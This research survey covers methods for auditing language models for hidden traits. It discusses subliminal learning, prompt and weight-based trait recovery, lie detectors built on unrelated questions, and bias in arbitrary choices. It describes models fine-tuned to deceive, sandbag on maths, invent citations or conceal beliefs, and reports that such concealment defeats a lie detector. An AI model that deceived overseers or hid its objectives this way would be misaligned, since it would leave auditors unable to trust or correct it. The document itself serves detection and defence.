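An auditor who doesn't know which trait to ask about can search for the instruction that best explains the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) does this with lists of numbers and produces a plain English description of the trait. Other researchers look for the trait in the weights of student models trained on the data.

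### Why the numbers identify the prompt

Suppose a teacher wrote its lists under a hidden system prompt $s^*$. The auditor can run the same model under any other prompt $s$ and measure how improbable the teacher's answers are. If $x$ is a request and $y$ is the teacher's answer, the average loss is

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\right]=H+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

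$H$ is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which doesn't depend on $s$. The other term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can't be negative and is zero when $s=s^*$, so no prompt can fit the data better than the true one. Hu and colleagues extend an earlier theorem to show that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same output probabilities, so the best-fitting prompt is unique.

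The proof assumes unlimited data, sampled at temperature 1 with no restrictions, but the experiments used 10,000 answers per dataset. Qwen's default settings also excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition, and the researchers discarded badly formatted answers. Any of these differences could make another prompt fit slightly better than the true one.

A bigger problem is finding the best prompt. There are far too many prompts to try them all, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a prompt fitting almost as well as the best one will mean almost the same thing.

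### How SALVE searches for the prompt

Hu and colleagues' method, Search-Aided Latent Verbalization (SALVE), leaves the model's weights unchanged and has three steps:

1. **Optimise a soft prompt.** A model turns each token into a vector before processing it. SALVE puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and changes them gradually to make the teacher's answers more probable. The vectors don't have to match real words, so the search can move in small steps.
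2. **Verbalize it.** SALVE asks the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model tries to put the soft prompt into words. It often gives a generic reply such as "You are a helpful assistant" or just repeats the request.
3. **Run a beam search.** SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. It samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, tries all 64 results as ordinary system prompts, and measures their loss on 256 of the teacher's answers. It keeps the best four and repeats this for up to 12 rounds, then returns the partial prompt with the lowest loss.

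Nobody fully understands why models can verbalize soft prompts, and the models sometimes invent details. SALVE therefore treats each reply as a guess and, as its last step, tests it against the data.

### What the search recovered

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on numbers from Qwen2.5 7B teachers they had told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. They compared it with several other methods of searching for a prompt. LARGO, which is older, also verbalizes a soft prompt, but then uses the text as the starting point for a new soft prompt. GBDA, PGD and GCG search directly for a string of tokens. In OPRO, GPT-5.4 mini proposes prompts after seeing some of the data and the scores of earlier proposals.

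| Prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal | How often the model chose the animal under this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
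| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

Three other variants that did not verbalize a soft prompt also failed in every run. Verbalization is therefore the essential step, and beam search adds little on this task. GBDA's prompts fit the data nearly as well as LARGO's but were gibberish, so a good fit is not enough to identify the trait.

OPRO's prompts were readable but didn't identify the animal. One described "a strict numeric puzzle solver". When the teacher's hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO found it in all five runs, so its failure with animals is more evidence that a reader can't see the preference in the numbers.

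A readable prompt can still be wrong. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data described a fascination with cats. An auditor should repeat the search several times and be suspicious if the runs disagree.

### Traits that the student did not acquire

Hu and colleagues then compared SALVE's results with those of training students on the same kind of data. They used four models, each as both teacher and student. The two Llama 3 students barely changed their favourite animals, but SALVE still recovered the animals from their teachers' numbers, so the data contained the information even though the usual training did not pass it on.

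If so, a different kind of training should work better. Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens or a string of emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. They reasoned that the extra tokens would give training more places to store something like a new instruction. In a separate test, they trained only the vectors that represent the input tokens. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in the Llama models.

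This is another reason not to clear a dataset just because a student trained on it seems normal.

When Hu and colleagues diluted the teacher's numbers with unrelated ones, SALVE began to find the animal only at about the concentration where students began to acquire the preference. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a system prompt, returning a prompt that named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the search tried such a prompt but rejected it because a different one fit better.

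The steering result matters because the most worrying traits would probably come from a teacher's training, and a short prompt may not describe them well. The researchers trained these steering vectors on examples, so this test is closer to that case than the system-prompt tests are.

### A test on real preference data

SALVE can also search data that no teacher wrote. Developers train models to favour better answers using preference datasets, which contain pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. In Logit-Linear Selection, introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues in 2026, a teacher scores each pair with and without a hidden prompt. The method keeps the pairs for which the prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the better answer, so the trait enters the dataset only through the choice of pairs.

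Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public dataset, using a prompt that told the teacher to be extremely sycophantic, that is, to always agree with the user. They made a second selection with a prompt describing an evil AI. Students trained on these pairs became more sycophantic or more misaligned, including those from model families unrelated to the teacher.

SALVE then searched for prompts three times with each of five models. To score the results, Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and made five predictions about how training on the data would change a model. In a separate request, it judged whether any prediction matched the real trait. Hu and colleagues repeated this ten times per prompt.

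For sycophancy, nine of the 15 prompts led to a match at least 80% of the time, and each of the five models produced at least one of those nine. One prompt included the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say". The misalignment data also gave high scores for most models. Prompts from randomly chosen pairs nearly always scored close to zero. In one exception, SALVE returned an empty prompt and Claude still guessed sycophancy 40% of the time, so a low but positive score for such a common fault is weak evidence.

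The recovered prompts also contained irrelevant material. In one, the speaker promised only compliments, then warned that they were "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor who didn't already know the trait would have to work out which part came from the data.

This test is more realistic than the animal experiments, but the answers in Tulu 2.5 are meaningful text, so the selected pairs may contain faint signs of agreeableness that could not appear in lists of numbers.

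### Finding what several datasets have in common

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), a method that searches for a trait by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. The auditor has the teacher do several unrelated tasks, then fine-tunes a separate copy of one starting model on each set of answers. If the teacher has a preference for owls, every copy should shift slightly towards that preference, while the skills each copy gains should depend on its task.

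Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights of copy $j$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change across $m$ copies. The scatter matrix

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top$$

records how much the changes vary in each direction. STIFLE's estimate of the trait's direction is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

In effect, this divides the average movement in each direction by its variance. Suppose the copies move an average of 10 units towards better coding, with a variance of 25, and 2 units towards owls, with a variance of 0.04. Coding gets a weight of 10/25, or 0.4, and owls get 2/0.04, or 50, so the smaller but steadier movement towards owls dominates the estimate.

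Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions:

- **The trait is consistent.** Every dataset moves the weights towards the trait, and by a more even amount than towards any shared skill.
- **The tasks don't require the trait.** Datasets that exercise a skill more do not also carry more of the trait.
- **The datasets vary.** Changes specific to one task point in unrelated directions and cancel out in the average.

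The bound depends on each direction's inconsistency, which is its variance divided by the square of its average. In the example, inconsistency is 0.01 for owls and 0.25 for coding. If the skills account for at least as much of the average change as the trait does, the share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most $(0.01/0.25)^2$, or 0.16%, plus a small error from imperfect assumptions.

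### Names, colours and a love of lions

To test STIFLE, Egan and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B teachers with a favourite animal do ten tasks. In six, the teachers continued lists of numbers, people's names, colours, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. In the other four, they wrote code, solved maths problems, answered common-sense questions and summarised news stories.

Some of the names openly reflected the teacher's favourite animal. GPT-4.1 checked each list for references to it, even subtle ones. For the teacher that preferred lions, it kept only 5,590 of 24,857 correctly formatted lists of names, and the names it removed most often were Lionel and Leo. For the teacher that preferred giraffes, it kept 25,430 of 31,294. A reader might have spotted some preferences in the unfiltered names, but nobody has done so with numbers.

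The filtered names still strongly transmitted all nine animal preferences the researchers tested. Other tasks were less consistent. Students trained on news summaries from a whale-loving teacher named whales almost 100% of the time, but summaries from a giraffe-loving teacher had no effect.

For each task, Egan and colleagues computed the trait direction from the other nine tasks, then removed some or all of that direction from the student's weights. This suppressed the preference without reducing task performance in their main examples, which were owls and butterflies on five tasks. However, the performance test for the lists was easy, because it checked only whether the model followed the required format.

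An auditor can find out what the direction means by exaggerating the edit and reading the model's answers. When Egan and colleagues subtracted about five to eight times the component, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Larger edits made the model incoherent. Subtracting more than the whole component pushes the weights in the opposite direction from training, yet the animal still appeared. This check is therefore probably better at revealing the subject of the preference than at revealing whether the model likes or dislikes it.

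Egan and colleagues warn that STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, and they recommend using it only for screening. Their experiment compared nine changes across about 20 million adjustable weights. In a space that large, nine changes will almost always agree exactly along some direction, so evidence of a trait has to come from what the model does after the edit, not from the agreement alone.

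STIFLE can also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others. Egan and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless because students would not reliably acquire such a trait. Their argument is less reassuring for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, and they have not tested any.

### Reading the trait from a trained student

If someone has already trained the student, the auditor may be able to identify its trait without the data, using only the weights before and after training. Amjith and colleagues introduce a weight lens, which converts the change in a student's weights into scores for words. The highest-scoring words suggest what the student learned. The lens identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, and the 35 traits included animals, colours, patterns and art styles.

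Amjith and colleagues found the subject of a trait easier to detect than the attitude towards it, as in their test with cats. They used a model that processes both text and images, trained students only on numbers, and measured the students' internal representations of 160 unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, these representations had shifted towards those of pictures of the trait's subject. For owls and the colour crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved the subject, hated it or only thought about it.

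In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a model's activations instead of its weights. They ran the first few words of unrelated text through the model before and after it was fine-tuned, and measured the average difference in its activations. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, its output resembled the fine-tuning data. The method worked on several kinds of specially trained models, including students from subliminal learning experiments.

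This is a useful parallel to arbitrary choices, because the input is unrelated to the trait, yet the model's response to it contains information about the trait. But the auditor needs white-box access. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Amjith and colleagues' students trained only on numbers, so the weight lens may work less well on models with more varied training.

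### Why an audit can miss the trait

A trait can reach a student model in different ways, and an audit suited to one may miss another. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) demonstrates this with three cases.

The first is the small digit-recognition network in which Cloud and colleagues had shown subliminal learning. Madl predicted how much a student would learn before training it, using a measure called coverage:

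$$\text{coverage}=\cos(d_0,\hat u_T).$$

Here $d_0$ is the direction of the student's first training step, and $\hat u_T$ is the direction in which the teacher's weights moved during its own training. The theorem about one small step implies that the student moves towards the teacher, and coverage measures how directly it does so. Across 54 kinds of random training input, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the students' later accuracy.

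Coverage failed in the second case, in which language models learned to favour a single word. Madl removed the word from the student's training targets, but the student still learned to favour it. With brand names, the probability of the removed word rose to 40% on average. The student picked up the preference from words entangled with the removed one. For example, a teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "six" and "eight", and a student that copies those increases also gives more probability to "seven".

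This effect did not require a shared starting model, because separately trained models often have similar relationships between words. An auditor who saw low coverage and different starting models would have wrongly concluded that the data was safe.

After training, though, the favoured word was easy to find. Madl compared each student's word probabilities with those of students whose teachers had no special preference, and flagged the word with the most unusual increase. This method didn't require knowing the word in advance, and it distinguished affected students from unaffected ones with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.996.

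Sycophancy, the third case, was harder to identify. Madl removed words of agreement and correction from the training targets, but a Gemma 3 student still acquired 63% of its teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. The scan detected something unusual but could not identify the behaviour, because no single word was responsible. Editing the flagged words did not reduce the sycophancy.

The training requests in this case still contained people's factual claims, so the data was related to the trait. SALVE appeared three months later, and nobody has tried it on these students. Its success with sycophantic preference data is encouraging, but Madl's data had a different source and format.

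### Answers that are close but wrong

An audit can also find a trait similar to the real one rather than the real one itself. In Zhao and Zhong (2026), *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than the probability of answering "emerald".

Zhao and Zhong measured such effects for 30 traits at a time, including cities, animals and colours. The teacher's trait gained the most in about 25% of 900 cases, compared with 3% if the ranking were random. In the other 678 cases, some other trait gained more. In 508 of these, at least one of the traits that gained more belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of colours. An auditor could use the pattern of increases to narrow down the possibilities, but should not assume that the trait with the largest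 increase is the teacher's.

The same study provides evidence on how numbers transmit preferences. Zhao and Zhong measured how a teacher's prompt changed its activations, added that change to an untrained model's activations, and recorded which answers became more likely. Across 12 settings, these shifts correlated with the students' actual changes at 0.35 to 0.81. Measures based on entangled numbers usually did much worse. This favours the steering-vector explanation but doesn't settle the dispute.

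### What each method requires

None of these methods works on a commercial service's text alone. The table summarises what an auditor needs for each.

| Method | Access | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | Weights of the teacher's model, or sometimes another model for preference data | 10,000 answers or 25,000 preference pairs | About 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU per search for the number data |
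| STIFLE | Weights of the teacher's starting model, and answers from the teacher | Several varied datasets, with up to 10,000 answers each in the experiments | One fine-tuning run per dataset, then tests of the edited model |
| Weight lens | Student's weights before and after training | None | No extra training |
| Activation differences | Student's activations before and after training | A sample of unrelated text | No extra training |
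| Coverage | Teacher's weights before and after training, and the student's starting weights | The planned training data | One calculation of the student's first step |
| Word scan | Student's word probabilities | Neutral prompts | A set of unaffected students for comparison, 30 in Madl's main check |

SALVE is the most practical choice for a developer that wants to check a dataset before training on it.

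The traits in these tests were also simple. Most were a favourite animal, colour or word, and even the evil AI came from a three-sentence prompt. Hu and colleagues note that a single prompt can express much less than fine-tuning, so SALVE may recover only a dataset's most obvious effect. A model that is honest with most people but deceives them in particular circumstances would be much harder to describe in a sentence or summarise as one direction in its weights.

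## Whether arbitrary answers reveal honesty, preferences or values

An auditor who sees only a service's text can look for a hidden trait by asking questions unrelated to it and checking the answers for a pattern. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly for lying. They have also looked for preferences and social biases in choices between equal options.

### Catching a lie with unrelated questions

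Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, started from the guess that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently from one that has told the truth. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. After a suspected lie, ask the model a yes/no question from a fixed list of 48.
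2. Reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, until the list is finished.
3. Give the answers to a logistic regression, which assigns each one a weight and turns the total into a probability that the model lied.

Half of the 48 questions concern lying or the previous statement, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to tell falsehoods?" Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no clear answer. Most of those are nonsense ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"), but a few are strictly content-free, including a request to flip a coin and write yes or no. Asking "Did you just lie?" did not help, because GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie.

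The researchers trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, which they had told either to lie or to be honest, and then applied it unchanged elsewhere. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for detectors that each used one type of question. In the last column, the detectors used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers.

| Lies tested | About lying | Factual | No clear answer | No clear answer, with probabilities |
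|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, lying about one topic only | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, role-play with a reason to lie | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Other models told to lie | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The transfer to other models surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. But with only the text of the model's answers, the questions with no clear answer worked poorly in the two more realistic GPT-3.5 tests. In one of these tests, the model played a pet-shop assistant trying to sell a breed of dog with health problems. The probabilities carried much more information than the words.

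The detector with all 48 questions also had some outright failures. It scored 0.46 on one of five fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. In two multiple-choice tests, a hint in the prompt pushed GPT-3.5 towards a wrong answer, and the detector scored 0.42 on one and 0.69 on the other. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which score belongs to which hint.)

### What the detector responds to

The truly arbitrary choices contributed little, judging by the question weights listed in the appendix. In the detector that used only the 14 questions with no clear answer, the coin flip had a weight of 0.50, and two requests to continue a "random sequence" of yes and no had weights of 0.71 and 0.04, compared with 1.86 for a question about blob fish dancing ballet.

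The eight questions with the largest weights were all absurd or unanswerable, and the detector treated "no" as the honest answer to each. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may think the blob fish question has an obvious answer and then lie about it. Alternatively, a model that has been lying may simply be more likely to answer "yes".

They tried to rule out the first explanation by telling GPT-3.5 to lie once and then be truthful. Only two of 16 prompts produced this behaviour. With those two, the detector based on factual questions found nothing. The detector based on questions with no clear answer gave an average lie probability of 0.33, compared with 0 after honest prompts. The second detector is therefore probably picking up something besides further lying, but two prompts are weak evidence.

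The detector's output closely followed how often the model would lie next, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 across many prompts and conversations. It raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and it missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It therefore seems to detect a readiness to lie, which is closer to a disposition than a single false statement is. In most tests, though, a prompt had just created that readiness, so it was not a stable trait of the model.

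An auditor also has to choose a threshold, the score at which to raise an alarm. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some of their tests needed a different threshold from the rest. In an independent follow-up, *my first post* (piernikowyludek, 2024), the detector worked about as well on GPT-4o as on GPT-3.5, but each model needed a very different threshold. Setting a threshold requires labelled lies, which an auditor does not have for an unknown model.

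### Retests on models trained to conceal something

The most demanding retest is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained a new version of the detector for each model they tested, using 50 unrelated questions and the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

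The method worked on open models told to lie, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.74 to 0.94 across models, and it tended to do better on more capable ones. The researchers could not use it on models whose reasoning they could not switch off, such as gpt-oss. Bruckner's one-word audit has the same limitation.

They then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One type deliberately did badly at maths questions in English, another invented citations about AI safety, and another believed the user was female. The models discussed these secrets in their hidden reasoning but denied them when asked. On these models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so a better threshold would have helped only a little.

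The detector's balanced accuracy was still only 0.51 when the researchers used a system prompt, rather than training, to give an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender, so training was not the main cause of the failure. The detector had learned to recognise models that give wrong answers to factual questions, and a model that denies knowing something apparently doesn't answer unrelated questions in the same way.

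A language model that read the hidden reasoning did much better, at 0.82. The comparison favors that model, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret belief, to make sure the models being tested were lying. A model fine-tuned to make a false statement may have come to believe it, or may just repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, which makes earlier successes and failures hard to interpret.

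Directly questioning a model can also produce false confessions. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, not trained to hide anything, confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

This kind of detector had already performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies. Anthropic points out a more basic limit: a lie detector can only score assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

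### Predicting mistakes and detecting harmful prompts

Follow-up questions can help detect more than lies. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025), a model answers a question and then gets about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" A linear classifier takes the probability of "yes" for each follow-up as input. The follow-ups are about the answer, so they are not content-free, but the classifier uses only the probabilities and not the meaning of the questions.

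The classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 when predicting whether Llama 3 70B had answered a set of factual questions correctly. For GPT-4o mini on the same questions, it scored 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 from asking the model each question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed. On school maths problems, the follow-up questions gave 0.73 for GPT-4o mini, and no other method exceeded 0.56.

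Sam and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a system prompt that told a model to answer wrongly or to hide bugs in its code. The table compares the method with a classifier that used only the probabilities of the top few tokens in the original answer.

| Task | Model | Accuracy with follow-up questions | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | GPT-3.5 | 86.7% | 84.8% |
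| Yes/no questions | GPT-4o mini | 92.6% | 90.3% |
| Writing code | GPT-3.5 | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| Writing code | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88.5% |

The follow-ups helped more with code than with yes/no questions, where they added only about two percentage points, so most of the evidence was already in the original yes/no answer. In a control test, a classifier could distinguish GPT-4o mini with the harmless prompt "You are a helpful and cautious assistant." from GPT-4o mini without it only 54% of the time, so the method does not react to every change of system prompt. However, the classifier for the yes/no task learned from three harmful and three helpful prompts, and recognising known prompts is easier than recognising harmful intent in a new one, as with the political prompts in FLIPS.

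In a test on GPT-3.5, estimating the probabilities from repeated samples lowered AUROC by less than two points on a 100-point scale, so an auditor could use a service that returns only text. When the researchers replaced the questions with unrelated passages of text, the responses still helped to predict whether Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, though generally less well. Responses to irrelevant text can therefore contain information about a model's current state, although a mistake on one question is much narrower than a value or a hidden goal.

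### Separating a preference from a position

Choices between equal options seem a more natural place to look for preferences, though position bias and label bias can be mistaken for them. Position bias is a tendency to choose whatever comes first, or last, in a list. Label bias is a tendency to choose a particular label, such as the letter A, wherever it appears.

Suppose an auditor asks a model many times to choose between two equally qualified applicants, Anna and Ben, varying the order in which they appear and the letters that label them.

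| First option | Second option | Anna chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A: Anna | B: Ben | 80% |
| A: Ben | B: Anna | 40% |
| B: Anna | A: Ben | 73% |
| B: Ben | A: Anna | 50% |

The first row suggests a strong preference for Anna, but swapping the names, as in the second row, shows that much of it came from her place in the list or her letter. To measure each effect, the auditor converts the percentages to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives 1.39, −0.41, 0.99 and 0. The effects add on this scale if each one changes the gap between the logits by a fixed amount.

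- **Preference.** Anna comes first twice and has each letter twice, so averaging all four values cancels the other effects. The result is 0.49, which corresponds to choosing Anna 62% of the time.
- **Position.** The average is 1.19 when Anna comes first and −0.20 when she comes second. Half the difference is 0.70, enough to make an otherwise indifferent model choose the first option 67% of the time.
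- **Label.** The average is 0.69 when Anna is A and 0.29 when she is B. Half the difference is 0.20, or 55% for the letter A.

If the model chose the first option every time, this calculation would fail, and the position bias could hide a real preference. The auditor would then need probabilities instead of choices, or a format without a list.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that claim to have chosen at random between social groups. On its scale, 0% means a model always chose the same position, 100% means it always chose the same group, and 50% means it chose randomly. One 70-billion-parameter model scored between 70% and 98% on five collections of questions, so its answers mostly depended on the group. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, because a position bias and a preference can partly cancel each other out. If the score is the share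 of swapped pairs in which the model sticks to one person, the first two rows of the table would give 44%, even though neither effect is small.

### Asking again with the earlier answers in view

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, tried to separate preferences from habits by letting a model see its own earlier choices. They asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation, shuffling the options every time. For an answer $a$, the B-score is

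$$B(a)=P_{\text{single}}(a)-P_{\text{multi}}(a),$$

where $P_{\text{single}}$ is its share of the separate answers and $P_{\text{multi}}$ is its share within the one conversation. GPT-4o chose 7 as a random digit about 70% of the time when asked afresh and about 10% of the time when it could see its earlier answers, so 7 had a B-score of about 0.6.

The study tested eight models on 36 questions, covering nine topics with four wordings each. One wording asked for a random choice and another asked for the model's own preference. For GPT-4o, the average share of the most common answer fell from 77% to 29% on random choices, but only from 89% to 68% on preferences. Across all eight models, the average B-score was 0.41 for random choices and 0.27 for preferences.

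Vo and colleagues interpret an answer that survives repetition as a sign of a genuine preference. When they asked GPT-4o to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, it chose Biden over Trump every time, both in separate conversations and when asked repeatedly in the same one. But the wording of the questions may explain why its votes stayed the same when its random digits varied. A request for random digits gives the model a reason to vary its answers, while a voter who kept changing sides would seem inconsistent. The B-score can't distinguish a preference from a tendency to stand by an earlier answer. Starting the conversation with invented votes for Trump would help, because a model that was only being consistent should keep voting for him.

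The same experiment gives slight evidence that arbitrary choices can match stated preferences. When asked afresh to choose randomly between the two politicians, GPT-4o also favoured Biden. If such matches were common across topics and models, random picks might reveal preferences that a model won't state. But with only two options, a match will happen by chance half the time.

### Women, men and equal qualifications

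Many studies have looked for social biases in choices where a person's sex or ethnicity should make no difference. The results are often statistically clear, but they differ on which group is favored.

Models that invent people sometimes make most of them male. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only a set of answers to a personality test and asked them to describe the person who had answered. Llama 3.2 3B made every person male, and Llama 3.1 70B made 78% male. The 70B model's share was stable across ten repetitions, but it moved to 70% and 94% when the test answers were changed to two different extremes. The choice was therefore not entirely arbitrary, because the model also linked personality with sex.

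When models choose between people, they often favour women. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports an audit in which models chose one of five cards describing physicians, so each card had a 20% chance on average. Cards with typically female names were chosen 2.5 percentage points more often than those with male names. Compared with cards bearing names typical of White people, those with names typical of Hispanic and South Asian people were chosen almost 3 points more often, and those with names typical of Black people 1.3 points more often.

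These figures failed a check the researchers had planned, because different names that suggested the same sex and ethnicity also had significantly different success rates. A model that often picks the name Elara in stories may choose some doctors' names more often for equally obscure reasons, so the measured preference for a group is mixed with preferences for particular names. Using many names for each group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

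Hiring studies usually change only the name on a résumé, so the candidates are equally qualified. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. In one, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, and that simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked. In other studies, models gave less favourable advice to women and minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how the task is framed.

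The direction of a measured bias can even change within one study. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models given identical résumés rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. An auditor would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which gender the models favoured depending on whether they saw only the hiring decisions or only the salaries.

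It also matters how evenly matched the case is. For *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject requests in English and Dutch. Both models favoured younger people, women and African-Americans when the prompt stated these characteristics. But many requests got a nearly certain "yes" or "no" whoever made them, so the researchers also analysed the less certain ones separately, just as auditors look for border inputs.

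GPT-4o's results across studies show why it is risky to infer a value from an arbitrary detail. In Zhao and colleagues' coat descriptions, GPT-4o made 75% of the people male, but in the résumé rankings reported in *FAIRE* (2025), it placed women higher than men. The prompts were very different, and the versions of GPT-4o may have been too, but using the coat descriptions to predict its hiring decisions would have given the wrong direction. Both skews are real and can cause harm, but they look more like separate, task-specific patterns than signs of a single attitude to men and women.

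### The test that is missing

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's random picks or tie-breaks expose a deliberately concealed objective. The closest is the retest by Cooney and colleagues of a detector that uses unrelated questions. The detector failed, but most of those questions did not ask for arbitrary choices.

The direct test would be fairly easy to run, because the 13 models have been released. It would need control models with the same kind of fine-tuning but no secret, since any fine-tuning can change a model's favourite number. It would also need several separately trained models for each objective, so that a classifier could be trained on some and tested on the others.

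## How far an auditor can rely on these probes

A probe that can't detect a hidden objective may still be good at recognising a model, so an auditor has to judge each use separately. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality tests, and their standards carry over well. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) sets out several of these standards.

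A probe should give the same result when the auditor repeats it, apart from chance variation. Psychologists call this reliability and often measure it as the correlation between two runs of a test. In standard test theory, a test can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. If two runs of a probe correlate at 0.49, the probe can't correlate above 0.7 with any trait.

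The result should also stay the same under harmless changes, such as a different host. The auditor should have evidence of validity, meaning that the probe measures what the auditor says it measures. Finally, the probe should reveal something that direct questions don't. Identity probes easily meet this last standard because models often misstate which model they are. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

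The table applies these standards to the five uses of arbitrary outputs.

| Use | Same result on repetition | Same result after harmless changes | Evidence that it measures the named thing | More than direct questions reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Strong | Fairly good, but new hosts, added prompts and long conversations cause errors | Strong for known models | Yes |
| Configuration | Strong for low temperatures, weaker for similar system prompts | Largely untested | Good for known instances, weak for new ones | Yes, because providers rarely disclose every setting |
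| Change | Strong in the laboratory | Weak, because new hardware can also cause an alarm | Shows that something changed, but not what | Yes, because providers often don't announce changes |
| Training history | Moderate | Weak after heavy retraining | Shows resemblance, but not descent | Sometimes |
| Disposition | Strong for the bias itself, unknown for any trait behind it | Weak, because wording and order can change the result | Only for planted traits, mostly with access to weights | Not shown |

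*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that these probes can identify a model. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound." Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. In a blinded test, Parikh queried ten of the models through another host under code names and recorded every guess before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right, although some of the reference answers may have come from that host too. Adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and adding a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16.

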